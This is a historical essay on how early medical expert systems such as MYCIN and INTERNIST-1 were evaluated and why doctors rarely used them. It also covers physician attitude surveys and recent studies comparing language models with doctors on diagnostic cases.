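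MYCIN did not win approval from a majority of the judges in three cases, and in all three it had chosen penicillin alone. For a patient with meningococcal meningitis, four judges would have done the same, while the other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism. Penicillin would have worked in all three patients. The treating doctors, by contrast, gave two or three drugs to eight of the patients, though one drug or none would have been enough for six of them. Judges could therefore mark a treatment "not acceptable" because they were more cautious than the prescriber, even when it would have worked.

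The prescribers missed a treatable organism seven times, five of them in one patient with tuberculous meningitis. A subtle clue was that the patient's headache and other symptoms had lasted a week before admission. MYCIN checked for such risk factors every time. Even so, in one case, two of the eight judges marked its recommendation of tuberculosis drugs as unacceptable.

Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the data in 1979 to see how consistent the judges had been. Two judges picked at random agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable 59 per cent of the time. This was only slightly more than the 50 per cent or so expected by chance, given that the judges accepted 53.5 per cent of all prescriptions. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, fewer than six of the eight judges took the same side. Letsinger also found 37 ratings in which judges contradicted themselves, for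 example by accepting a treatment from one prescriber and rejecting the same treatment from another. Some judges had probably reacted to the doses, despite instructions to ignore them.

Letsinger then treated the eight judges, who were national authorities on meningitis, as prescribers and scored them by one another's standards. They averaged 70 per cent, and four of them outscored all ten of the original prescribers, including MYCIN.

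When the judges did not know which advice came from MYCIN, a majority approved it in 70 per cent of the meningitis cases, compared with about 75 per cent of the bacteremia cases in the earlier test. The two tests involved different patients and a different disease, so comparing them does not show how much prejudice had lowered MYCIN's earlier score. Mixing the program's advice with that of human doctors was more useful, because it allowed the two to be compared. No faculty specialist won the approval of most judges in more than five cases out of ten, so the team's original target of 90 per cent had been unrealistic for anyone.

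### INTERNIST-1 and the case conferences

Miller, Pople and Myers could test INTERNIST-1 against a firmer standard because it made diagnoses, which a pathologist could often confirm. They took their cases from the clinicopathological conferences of the Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes. At these conferences, an invited expert, the discussant, receives a written account of a difficult case and reasons towards a diagnosis in front of an audience. The pathologist then announces what the patient had.

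Miller and colleagues chose conferences from 1969 because they had not used any from that year while developing the program. They gave the program only the findings the discussant had seen. The 19 cases included 43 major diagnoses, and the researchers counted how many the program, the hospital's own doctors and the discussants got right.

| Major diagnoses | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital doctors | Discussants |
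|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and stated as definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct and listed as the likeliest | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses given | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 got 25 of the 43 diagnoses right, compared with 28 for the hospital doctors and 35 for the discussants, but it named slightly fewer diseases that the patients did not have. It was right seven times when the hospital doctors or the discussant had missed the diagnosis, which suggests that it might have helped even doctors who were more accurate overall.

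The selection of cases favoured the program. Project members first read the final diagnoses of all 42 conferences and discarded the 23 cases with a major diagnosis that INTERNIST-1 did not yet contain. This was a fair way to test how well the program reasoned, and Miller and colleagues explained it openly, but a doctor on a ward does not know in advance which patients have a disease the program covers. The researchers estimated that it covered 70 to 75 per cent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If it got 58 per cent of those right, as it did here, it would get a little over 40 per cent right in an unselected set.

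The discussants were trying to teach as well as to get the diagnosis right. Benjamin Castleman, who edited the conferences, wrote in 1960 that a logical and instructive analysis mattered more than the correct diagnosis. He thought that if a discussant dealt well with the practical problems of an obscure case, "it doesn't matter if the answer is wrong" (Massachusetts General Hospital's *History of the MGH Case Records*).

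INTERNIST-1's most common error, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. In one patient it diagnosed liver failure affecting the brain and used that diagnosis to explain low blood potassium. Low potassium helps bring on this complication, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the deficiency. It also counted related findings twice, as Warner's program had. For example, bile pigment in the blood usually spills into the urine, but INTERNIST-1 gave a liver disease points for both. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

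### What the tests left out

Both programs were tested on findings that other people had already collected. MYCIN worked from summaries of hospital charts, and INTERNIST-1 from case reports that doctors had edited for publication. Each report also had to be translated into INTERNIST-1's vocabulary of about 3,550 findings and entered as a single list, because the program could not record the order of events. Project members had read the correct diagnoses by then, so if they also entered the findings, they could have unintentionally biased the entries towards them.

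Neither evaluation measured how long a consultation took. No doctor treating a patient saw the advice, so neither evaluation could show whether doctors would have followed it or whether patients would have done better. The Leeds trials did collect findings at the bedside, and the largest tracked operations and deaths.

The hard cases were also a limitation. Yu and colleagues defended them, arguing that a random sample of meningitis patients would have been too uniform to test either the program or the specialists. That is reasonable for measuring expertise, but every patient in a case conference has something seriously wrong, so these cases barely penalize a program that diagnoses rare diseases too often. On an ordinary ward, as at Leeds, many patients have nothing that needs treatment.

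The MYCIN team knew that its tests were incomplete. *The Problem of Evaluation* listed nine steps from the first design to general release. The fourth was testing the quality of the advice, and the fifth, which almost no expert system had reached, was testing whether users accepted the program. The team reasoned that if doctors rejected a program that had passed the fourth step, the cause must be something other than the quality of its advice, perhaps the terminal or the wording of the questions.

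A program that does well on a specialist's summary may do much worse when an ordinary user enters the findings at two in the morning. Warner's program gave the right diagnosis a much lower probability when it worked from a resident's observations than from a cardiologist's. Doctors who reject a program's advice under these conditions may be right that the advice is poor.

### Doctors with a language model

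Medical AI now relies heavily on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary prose. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 randomised trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, gave 50 doctors written cases. Half could use GPT-4, then a leading model, alongside their usual reference sources. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

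A trial designed like the MYCIN study would have recorded only the last of these results, and the model would have counted as a success. The doctors had access to the better answer, but it hardly changed what they wrote.

GPT-4 is several generations old and later models are much stronger, but their effect on doctors remains mixed. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found that doctors were more accurate with a model's help but tended to trust it when it was wrong. In another clinical trial, certified diagnostic software saved doctors time without making their diagnoses more accurate, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

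### The case conferences again

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 conferences from 2017 to 2025 into interactive exercises, using the same journal series that INTERNIST-1 was tested on. The doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. Like Gorry's program, the doctor or model has to decide which tests are worth ordering. Each visit costs 300 dollars, and the test prices come from an American health system's list.

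A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and releases a finding only when someone asks for it specifically. At first it answered "not available" when a test did not appear in the published report, but this hinted that the question was on the wrong track, so the researchers had it invent a plausible result instead. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possibly improper, but none of those revealed the diagnosis.

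A third model, OpenAI's o3, graded the answers on a scale that physicians had written. The best-scoring system also ran on o3, so the model was partly grading its own answers. Physicians regraded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with o3 on five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. MYCIN's judges agreed less often, but they were grading treatments and had no published answer to compare them with.

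Experienced American and British physicians got 20 per cent of the cases right, at an average cost of 2,963 dollars. By itself, o3 got 78.6 per cent right at a cost of 7,850 dollars. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses and updates the probabilities, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to needless expense and one checks for errors. Using o3, the system got 79.9 per cent right at a cost of 2,397 dollars, so the panel greatly reduced the cost but added little accuracy.

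*Science* published a later version of the study in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system scored 83 per cent with newer models, and 80 per cent on a separate set of emergency department cases. Doctors got 22 per cent of the conference cases right without reference material, 36 per cent with textbooks and internet searches, and 47 per cent of the emergency cases, according to the Korean reporter 박 (2026) in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

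These doctors were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals send such patients to specialists or teams. In INTERNIST-1's test, the doctors at the Massachusetts General Hospital found 65 per cent of the major diagnoses and the discussants found 81 per cent. The cases and the scoring were different, and the discussants started with the whole written case, so the figures are not directly comparable. But they suggest that the size of the model's lead depends heavily on which doctors it is compared with and what information they have. A lead of 47 points over generalists with reference books is still very large, and INTERNIST-1 had no lead over the hospital's doctors.

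In another comparison, published in *Science* in spring 2026, OpenAI's o1 did better than physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including cases taken from the records of real emergency patients. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), such models may be most useful for second opinions early in care, when doctors have little information, but should only supplement doctors' judgment until prospective trials have been done.

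In September 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that, for the thinking part of medicine, AI alone will probably give better care than a doctor alone or a doctor with AI. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied that some of the studies they cited were simulations and that others contradicted them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported both sides in *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026).

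Goh's trial gives Emanuel and Khosla some support, since GPT-4 on its own beat the doctors who were using it. But the cases in that trial were already written up. Whyte pointed to a February 2026 paper in *Nature* in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. Patients leave things out and don't know which details matter, while Microsoft's gatekeeper answered every well-put question clearly and in clinical language. Microsoft has arranged a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in its emergency department and on its wards, where MAI-DxO will depend on findings that someone must collect from real patients.

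## The argument over why clinicians did not use the programs

By the late 1970s several programs had matched specialists in tests, yet few doctors consulted one unless they worked near its developers. Researchers had been trying to explain this reluctance for years. In 1966 Stephen Yarnall and Richard Kronmal described a "psychological resistance" among physicians and gave three reasons for it. Doctors diagnosed in their own individual ways and disliked attempts to systematize the process. Many of the systems gave them more work without immediately benefiting them or their patients. And doctors, like many lay people, feared computers as strange machines that might spoil their relationship with patients or even replace some doctors. Andrew Lea quotes the passage in *Digitizing Diagnosis* (2023) and adds that pioneers of medical computing often complained that physicians had a worse "computer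 allergy" than any other profession.

Yarnall and Kronmal classed both extra work without a gain and fear of displacement as psychological problems. But a busy doctor who declines extra work that brings no gain is hardly showing a psychological problem. The fault is in the system, and its builders can correct it, whereas they can only argue against a belief about the future such as the fear of displacement. For the next thirty years, people in the field disagreed mainly about how much of the blame lay with the doctors and how much with the programs.

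### Schwartz's forecast for 2000

William Schwartz, a Tufts kidney specialist who wanted the programs to succeed, wrote the best-known statement of what doctors had to fear from them. His *Medicine and the Computer. The Promise and Problems of Change* appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in December 1970. Schwartz, who later worked on Gorry's kidney failure program, predicted that computers would extend the doctor's intellect and in some cases largely replace it. In frequent dialogue with the doctor, the computer would keep track of the history, examination and laboratory results, point out the most likely diagnoses and suggest the safest next step. Schwartz thought this could produce a basically different health-care system by 2000, with a different role for the doctor, different kinds of people entering the profession and a different medical education.

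Politicians were then promising medical care to many more people, and using computers for part of a doctor's reasoning would affect how many doctors the country needed and how good the care was. Schwartz expected the change to cause psychological, organisational, legal, economic and technical problems. He thought doctors would see the programs as a threat to their jobs and standing.

On this reading, doctors had reasons beyond prejudice to be wary. If Schwartz's prediction for 2000 was right, a doctor who felt threatened in 1970 had understood the situation. If it was wrong, the threat was small, but doctors also had little reason to use the programs.

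The programs of 1970 gave only weak support to Schwartz's forecast, which extrapolated from a few tasks to a large part of a doctor's reasoning. The programs read electrocardiograms, took histories from patients, analyzed disorders of the body's acid balance or, like Gorry and Barnett's, chose the next test for a small group of diseases.

The forecast also put the builders in an awkward position, which Lea calls the "dilemma of application", a term from science studies. Doctors would adopt a program only if it did not make them feel threatened or undermined, but the reason for having it was that their abilities were limited and they needed help. Ledley and Lusted's assurance in 1959 that computers would aid physicians and not replace them addressed the fear of being replaced, but not the implication that doctors' abilities were limited.

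### The 1975 workshop

The builders discussed the problem in June 1975 at the Rutgers workshop, where the MYCIN, INTERNIST-1, CASNET and Present Illness teams showed their programs. *An Opening Chapter of the First Generation of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Kulikowski, 2015) describes the workshop as the first of a series that helped researchers and clinicians share ideas and comment on the field's prospects. Nobody prepared a formal paper, and the proceedings instead summarise recordings of five panels, in which the speakers are franker than they would have been in a journal. But nearly all of them were building or funding such programs, so the doctors who avoided computers appear only in other people's descriptions.

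William Yamamoto, the clinical engineer from George Washington University, told the opening panel that mentioning artificial intelligence to physicians aroused "a basic hostility". Doctors had already handed the intravenous drips, the drugs and the preparation for surgery to other staff. They had kept what they considered the intelligence, and the new field's name implied that machines could take that over too. Yamamoto had found that people took the subject more calmly when it was called "artificial behavior".

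Yamamoto thought the hostility was only part of the problem, and that the "street physician" would stay unconvinced until programs could do many more of the things that doctors consider intelligent. Yamamoto hoped that clinical leaders such as Jack Myers and Schwartz would take an interest and teach their students that thought processes have a structure that people can experiment with on a machine.

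If Yamamoto was right, doctors should have welcomed computers in areas further from the part of the job they guarded. To some extent they did. Donald Lindberg of the University of Missouri, who chaired the advisory group for the shared computer at Stanford, said that pathologists were probably the first specialists to use computers, followed by radiologists, and that both were now committed to them. But he attributed this to the kind of work they did. Pathologists' laboratories produced a lot of numbers, and radiologists were also used to working with quantities and had images to record. The same history therefore supports a more mundane explanation, that doctors took up computers wherever the data already existed in a form a machine could use.

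### What the programs were for

Lindberg wanted artificial intelligence to do medical work that nobody could do without a computer. Medicine had no uniform vocabulary, so researchers could not learn systematically from clinical records. It had no general method for noticing unsuspected links, such as the one between thalidomide and birth defects, and Lindberg thought it was no better prepared to catch the next one than it had been ten years earlier. Nobody could properly manage files large enough to show how diseases such as multiple sclerosis vary from place to place. These tasks do not compete with a doctor's work at the bedside, so they would have provoked much less of the hostility that Yamamoto described.

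Lindberg nevertheless admired INTERNIST-1. He saw little importance in automating a consultant, since American medicine trained very good ones, even if it could not produce another Jack Myers. He valued the program because it made a consultant's diagnostic rules available where there was no consultant.

Myers replied that such programs would continue to help with diagnosis even in leading hospitals, but only in a limited number of cases, since hardly any physician needed one for common symptoms. The paramedical staff who were taking over some of the care might need one, however, and a student could type in "shortness of breath" and get a thorough list of possible causes. Myers also suggested using the programs to measure the competence of students and qualified doctors, which may have added to the unease of clinicians who already felt threatened.

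Myers had made an important concession. A hospital specialist will seldom use a program that helps only with the occasional baffling patient, so low use is not evidence of hostility. Nurses, family doctors and the Navy's submarine corpsmen might have wanted advice every day, but Myers's program for difficult cases in internal medicine was not designed around their work.

Aran Safir, the ophthalmologist on the CASNET project, thought the whole field had chosen the wrong product. Doctors, in Safir's view, needed something "so terribly mundane" that academics had no interest in it. They did not need a diagnostic aid for serious internal disease. Safir suspected that the problem might be almost insoluble, because the people who could supply solutions did not want to study the problems that doctors wanted solved. Safir advised starting young doctors on displays and services that they understood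 and did not find threatening, then moving them on to something more scientific once they enjoyed using a terminal. Safir also warned the computer scientists that they were meeting a very biased sample of doctors, and said that "freak" was probably the best word for a doctor interested in something so far from medical practice.

Even sympathetic doctors found the programs awkward to consult. Doctors present a patient to one another in a standard order, and Peter Szolovits, a computer scientist at MIT, reported that Schwartz refused to listen to a case in any other order. MYCIN asked for facts in whatever order its rules required. Stanton Axline, one of the project's infectious disease specialists, defended this by arguing that a consultant does not have to reproduce everything about a case and may collect information in any order. Shortliffe admitted that the perfect program would let the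 doctor describe the case first and would then ask appropriate questions. That required a computer that understood ordinary English, which nobody had at the time.

### Who would finish them

Engle wanted to divide the thinking between people and machines, which required somebody who understood both. Safir proposed that computer scientists should work on the wards, as medical students do, because textbooks do not convey how complex and unreliable the data are. Doctors, in turn, should learn how a program stores and uses a clinical lesson. Safir said that watching glaucoma operations and eye measurements had greatly changed how Casimir Kulikowski's group at Rutgers interpreted the literature. He also thought that the two professions attracted different temperaments. Doctors have to make immediate decisions with poor data and inadequate theory, while nobody presses mathematicians for an immediate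 answer to an unsolved problem.

Schwartz wanted to begin with students, and argued that medical schools should teach problem-solving in the second year because by the fourth, students were so used to the traditional way of learning medicine that they would not examine how they made decisions. Schwartz also warned that large, reliable systems would take heavy investment over the next few decades, and wondered whether society would wait that long. To persuade the people who controlled the money, Schwartz suggested telling them that the work was really about understanding good clinical judgment and had nothing to do with computer programs.

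Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who had helped to start DENDRAL, thought no institution had the job of finishing the programs that researchers began. Academic groups were used to getting a program about 70 per cent of the way to being usable and then wanted to move on to something else. In the 1960s funders had given researchers ten years to show what they had done for society, he said, but now they gave them eighteen months. Unless field trials showed that a program did some intellectual task better or more cheaply, he did not expect public support to outlast the first grant for the shared computer.

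William Baker, of the National Institutes of Health, answered that the agency's guidelines already covered this last stage of development. Lindberg doubted that a guideline would lead to anyone doing the work, since university researchers almost never built finished production systems.

Lindberg also urged the computer scientists to be very slow to promise working systems, because turning a program that ran at a demonstration into one that colleagues could rely on was a far bigger job than it looked. Lindberg's colleagues had recently used a fully automatic machine for measuring gases in the blood. A technician only had to insert the tube, but the machine gave enough trouble that they were going back to a semi-automatic model "without a backward glance". They were switching because they wanted a machine that worked better, and not because they had anything against computers, which they had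 used for years.

Most of the workshop was about methods. During the panel on how to represent knowledge, Charles Safran, from the MIT group, remarked that the participants had talked very little about the eventual use of these systems.

### The 1979 verdict

Shortliffe, Buchanan and Feigenbaum reviewed the field in 1979 in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal. They covered seven approaches, including flow charts for routine care, databanks of past patients, Bayesian statistics, decision analysis and artificial intelligence, and concluded that almost no system was in use outside research. They also treated performance and acceptability as separate problems. A program could give excellent advice in a form that doctors would not accept, and making the advice more accurate might never change that.

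The three reviewers had an interest in the outcome. All were at Stanford and had worked on MYCIN, DENDRAL or both, and their review presented artificial intelligence as attractive largely because of the limits of the older methods. They hoped in particular that programs that could explain their reasoning would be easier to accept. But their finding applied equally to their own work, since MYCIN never went into routine use on the wards.

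Some programs did reach clinical use. De Dombal's program had been diagnosing emergency patients at Leeds since 1971, cancer specialists would soon adopt a program that managed chemotherapy protocols, and hospitals were already using computers to read electrocardiograms. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, name two other practical uses of rule-based programs: interpreting breathing tests and electrophoresis, which separates the proteins in a blood sample. The breathing-test program, PUFF, came out of the MYCIN project, and CASNET's builders worked on the one for electrophoresis. Both groups' consultation programs stayed in the laboratory, and both groups had more success with a program that read measurements and wrote a report.

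These modest programs required almost nothing from the doctor. An instrument supplied the data, the program drafted an interpretation, and a doctor who could read the same tracing checked it. Shortliffe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine: Weighing the Accomplishments, Hype, and Promise*, notes that in much of the world computers now produce the electrocardiogram report and a cardiologist approves it. Shortliffe has long found it much harder to get doctors to use a program they must operate themselves than to accept a printed report.

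Leeds is not a clear counter-example, even though its findings came from a doctor's examination. A research assistant typed them in, and most of the districts in north-west England that later tried the system dropped it from routine care within a year. The 1979 verdict is therefore accurate for consultation programs but too sweeping for computer-aided interpretation in general. An explanation based on doctors' dislike of computers must also account for the same doctors accepting computer-generated electrocardiogram reports.

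### The case for refusing

Nearly everyone at Rutgers assumed doctors should be using such programs and asked what was stopping them. Others thought doctors were right to refuse them, at least for some of the work.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had written ELIZA in the mid-1960s. In its most famous version it imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. It understood nothing, and Weizenbaum was disturbed to find that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as a first step towards automatic therapy. One of them, Kenneth Colby, suggested with two colleagues in 1966 that a computer could handle several hundred patients an hour. Colby was at the Rutgers workshop too, presenting PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient.

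Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* argued that computers ought not to do some tasks, whether or not they can. Therapy was the main example. In Weizenbaum's view, a therapist helps by understanding another person, which depends on having lived a human life. A program that only appears to understand deceives the patient, even if the patient feels better afterwards. A trial like Yu's cannot settle this objection, which would stand even if the program got better results than therapists.

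The argument is much weaker against a program that chooses antibiotics. A patient with meningitis needs the right drug quickly, and it is hard to see how giving the doctor a printed recommendation deprives anyone of respect. The argument is stronger against a program that takes a history, because a frightened person describing what is wrong may need someone to listen. Colby's defenders could reply that many people who needed a therapist had none, so the choice was often between a program and nothing.

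The worry that computers would dehumanise care spread well beyond psychiatry. *Will Computers Dehumanize Medical Care* (1984), a guest editorial in a journal for family doctors, described benefits as well. Computers could take over tedious work, improve medical records and make the intellectual burden of medicine manageable. The editorial cites research from the University of Pittsburgh suggesting that dealing properly with a patient with an undiagnosed problem can take at least 300,000 separate pieces of information, more than any unaided brain could hold. Even if the figure is right, it is a better argument for giving doctors a good reference tool than for giving them a program that tells them the diagnosis.

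Alvan Feinstein, a physician at Yale, attacked the programs on scientific grounds. He favored careful measurement, and his 1967 book *Clinical Judgment* had urged doctors to observe and classify their patients far more rigorously. He argued that Bayesian programs and decision analysis relied on numbers that nobody had properly measured and ignored distinctions that clinicians use all the time, such as how severe an illness is and how fast it is progressing. The title of his 1977 article mocked these methods, referring to "the haze of Bayes" and a "computerized Ouija board".

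A year later David Ransohoff and Feinstein explained one of the difficulties in detail. How often a finding turns up in a disease depends on which patients with the disease researchers study. A blood test for bowel cancer looked excellent at first but did much worse when researchers tried it on a wider range of patients, including people with early cancers.

In the appendicitis example, tenderness low on the right side had a frequency of 0.8. Suppose that figure came from patients whose appendicitis was well advanced, and that the frequency is only 0.5 among those who come to hospital early. For an early patient without the tenderness, the program would put the probability of appendicitis at 0.09 instead of the correct 0.21. A surgeon who sent home everyone below 10 per cent would send this patient home. Improving the formula would not help, because the error is in the table. Warner had reduced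 this problem for some heart defects by dividing them by severity.

David Croft's 1972 paper, *Is computerized diagnosis possible?*, had already drawn attention away from formulas. Croft tried a range of mathematical methods on the same liver disease data and found little difference in their performance. Croft concluded that the field was held back by a lack of standard disease definitions, a lack of large and reliable collections of cases, and the profession's unwillingness to accept the results. The first two problems gave doctors a fair reason not to accept them. A 1979 review for the US Navy reached a similar conclusion about the formulas.

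Engle feared the opposite, that doctors would accept the programs too readily. Lea quotes Engle's concern that some physicians were "only too anxious" to let a laboratory test or a computer decide for them. A printout does not show the doubtful choices that went into the program, and Engle expected some doctors to have trouble resisting its "aura of finality and correctness". Talk of "thinking machines" made this worse, because people might take the metaphor literally. Engle held that a doctor had to understand how a program worked before judging the value of its advice. By that standard, many doctors who declined to use the programs were right to do so, since they had no practical way to learn how they worked.

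### Explanations after the fact

In their 1987 *New England Journal* article, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits acknowledged that practising doctors might well wonder why the promised revolution had not occurred, and called the doctors' scepticism understandable. This time Schwartz and colleagues blamed the programs and said almost nothing about threatened status.

Companies had successfully used rule-based programs to find faults in telephone lines, plan maintenance at power stations and configure computers. These tasks were limited, and overlooking a faulty line does less harm than misdiagnosing a very sick patient. Internal medicine was too broad for rules. As the number of rules grew, new ones interfered with old ones in unforeseen ways that were hard to repair. Janice Aikins had worried about this when the MYCIN team was adding its meningitis rules.

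Programs that compared patients with disease profiles, such as INTERNIST-1, could not follow an illness as it developed, recognise how one disease alters the appearance of another, or allow for earlier treatment. Myers and Stephen Pauker, the cardiologist on the Present Illness Program, had discussed the problem of treatment at Rutgers. Myers had left therapy out of INTERNIST-1 because it radically changes the findings to expect. Pauker replied that ignoring therapy did not make the problem go away, and that for the program's purposes a doctor's treatment was, in a sense, another disease.

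By 1987 researchers were building programs that reasoned from causes. Such a program might detect that a patient had lost too little blood to explain the anaemia, and look for another source of bleeding or a laboratory mistake. Reasoning in this detail about every patient, including the simple ones, took too long even on a fast computer, so the newer programs began with superficial associations and reasoned in more detail only when those failed. Schwartz and colleagues thought a range of programs might still greatly assist doctors by 2000, but that this was highly unlikely to happen much sooner. The 1970 forecast had also given 2000 as the date, but had predicted that the profession would be transformed by then.

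The technical explanation fits INTERNIST-1, whose builders judged it too unreliable for the clinic. It does not fit the Leeds program, or MYCIN on meningitis, where MYCIN's advice was about as good as that of Stanford's specialists. Most doctors had also never seen these programs run, so they can hardly have avoided them because the rules interfered with one another.

Shortliffe spreads the blame more widely. At a European meeting in 1991, colleagues asked why there were so few studies of medical AI systems in routine use. As Shortliffe recalls, the answer was that the problems were difficult, that a system could disrupt clinicians' workflow, and that it was especially hard to introduce one smoothly without standards for connecting it to other systems. Programs were also hard to move between hospitals, because hospitals differed in culture, procedures and terminology, and because staff distrusted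 anything "not invented here". Of these reasons, only the distrust was the users' fault. Shortliffe adds that the field had repeatedly oversold itself, which supports Lindberg's warning about early promises. He says disappointment in the 1980s led to an "AI winter" in which research money dried up and people stopped using the term AI.

At Rutgers, Shortliffe had wondered whether Engle would be able to say, in a talk ten years later, that artificial intelligence had provided the solution everyone else had overlooked. In 1992, after thirty years of trying to build programs to diagnose blood diseases, Engle published the conclusion that it had not. Engle argued that experienced doctors recognise patterns they cannot spell out, so they cannot pass the skill on to a machine. Engle thought the field should stop trying to make computers act like diagnosticians and instead use them to give doctors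 relevant information when they are making decisions.

Engle's advice about what to give doctors was close to what Randolph Miller had done in rebuilding INTERNIST-1 as Quick Medical Reference. The general argument has held up less well. It shows that experts could not write their skill down as rules, but a program can also learn from examples, as the language models that now outscore physicians on the case conferences did. Engle's advice does not depend on that argument, because it is based on who makes the decision and what that person needs to make it well.

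Bonnie Kaplan, who studied the history of medical computing, questioned the assumption behind most of these explanations, that clinicians could be expected to use the programs. In *The Medical Computing "Lag"* (1987) and later work, Kaplan examined the complaint that medicine had fallen behind other fields in taking up computers. People had made this complaint since the 1950s and had given much the same reasons each time, with doctors' resistance prominent among them. Kaplan pointed out that a lag exists only in relation to an expected pace, and that the expectation came from enthusiasts who assumed that more computing meant progress. The word "resistance" carries the same assumption, because it treats use as normal and only non-use as needing explanation.

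Much of the evidence fits Kaplan's view. The pathologists and radiologists whom Lindberg described had taken up computers early and thoroughly, for work in which the benefit was obvious, and hospitals had bought computers for their accounts. Doctors had declined a particular product, the consultation program, which took up their time and mostly offered help with cases they seldom saw. Kaplan's view is harder to fit to the Leeds system. In most of the north-western districts that adopted it, doctors gave it up even though it had a fair chance of helping their patients, and calling the idea of a lag an enthusiasts' assumption does not explain why.

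## What surveys of doctors and patients found

Most claims about doctors' hostility to computers, including those at the Rutgers workshop, were based on personal experience. From the late 1960s a few researchers used questionnaires instead. Mayne and colleagues reported in 1968 that physicians had little interest or faith in computing, but most later surveys found doctors mildly in favour of it.

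### Hospital staff in the 1970s

In 1972, Startsman and Robinson published a questionnaire that others copied. They gave it to 338 people at a 500-bed university hospital: 84 medical students, 69 nursing students, 44 interns and residents, 42 members of the medical faculty, 39 nurses, 37 ancillary staff and 23 students of medical record-keeping. Only 86 were qualified doctors. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about whether computers were good and efficient, whether they would be willing to use one, and whether computers threatened jobs.

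The medical faculty gave the most favourable answers. Staff nurses, nursing students and ancillary staff gave the least favourable. Startsman and Robinson thought this was partly because these groups had had less contact with computers.

In 1979 Melhorn, Legler and Clark put the same 16 statements to 180 people at a general hospital, 44 of them medical faculty, and found no significant change. In both surveys the average score was 64 per cent of the maximum, which is mildly favourable, since 50 per cent would mean no opinion.

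In both surveys, people scored highest on whether computers were good and efficient, and lowest on whether they were willing to use them. This difference is more useful than the averages, which hide it. Many respondents evidently approved of computers as long as other people operated them. The questions were also about computers in general, so a doctor could think them excellent for hospital accounts without wanting one to suggest a diagnosis.

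### The Stanford survey

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 doctors only about the medical uses of computers, mostly about consultation programs. Of these doctors, 85 had signed up for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 had not registered and were Stanford faculty or local doctors affiliated with the university. The researchers had written to 149 such doctors, and 41 per cent replied.

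The first part of the questionnaire listed eight uses of computers, from keeping medical records to substituting for doctors in areas that had too few. On average, doctors accepted 5.5 of the eight, with surgeons accepting 4.4 and doctors in medical specialties 6.0. Neither years in practice nor experience with computers made a significant difference. Doctors were more willing to accept uses that helped them than uses that automated something they did themselves.

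In the second part, the doctors judged how likely 17 possible effects of consultation programs were. On average they expected only three: more government control of medical practice, patients blaming the program for mistakes in treatment, and higher costs. They were divided on whether the programs would threaten privacy. They thought it unlikely that the programs would reduce the need for specialists, damage a doctor's self-image or make patients think less of their doctors.

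Teach and Shortliffe took these answers as evidence against Schwartz's 1970 suggestion that doctors feared for their jobs and prestige. The evidence is reasonably good on jobs but weaker on prestige. Doctors' ratings of whether their self-image would suffer averaged only 0.32 on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers mean "unlikely". The answers varied so much that at least one doctor in nine, and probably many more, must have thought such damage likely. Some who felt threatened may also have preferred not to admit it, even on an anonymous form.

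In the third part, the doctors rated 15 things a consultation program might be required to do. The table gives the top three, two from the middle and the bottom three.

| The program should… | Average rating (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Explain its advice to the doctor | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
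| Respond to speech and not require typing | 0.26 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Teach and Shortliffe concluded that the doctors they surveyed would accept a program that made mistakes as a human specialist does, but would reject one that gave advice without giving reasons.

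The low rating for ease of use seems at odds with doctors' experience of real systems. The Stanford doctors also thought consultation programs were very unlikely to waste their time, and rated this the least likely of the effects listed. Yet some doctors who used the Leeds program complained about the time it took. Most of the Stanford doctors had never used a consultation program, and a doctor answering questions about a hypothetical one does not have patients waiting.

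Teach and Shortliffe gave the questionnaire again at the end of the tutorial, and half of those attending filled it in. The doctors said they understood about 25 computing concepts, up from 15. The average score for their demands rose from 0.44 to 0.72, and the order of importance stayed the same. Their acceptance of computers and their expectations did not change significantly. These doctors were favourable before they arrived, and what they learned mainly led them to ask more of the programs, though many people in the field had hoped that education would win doctors over.

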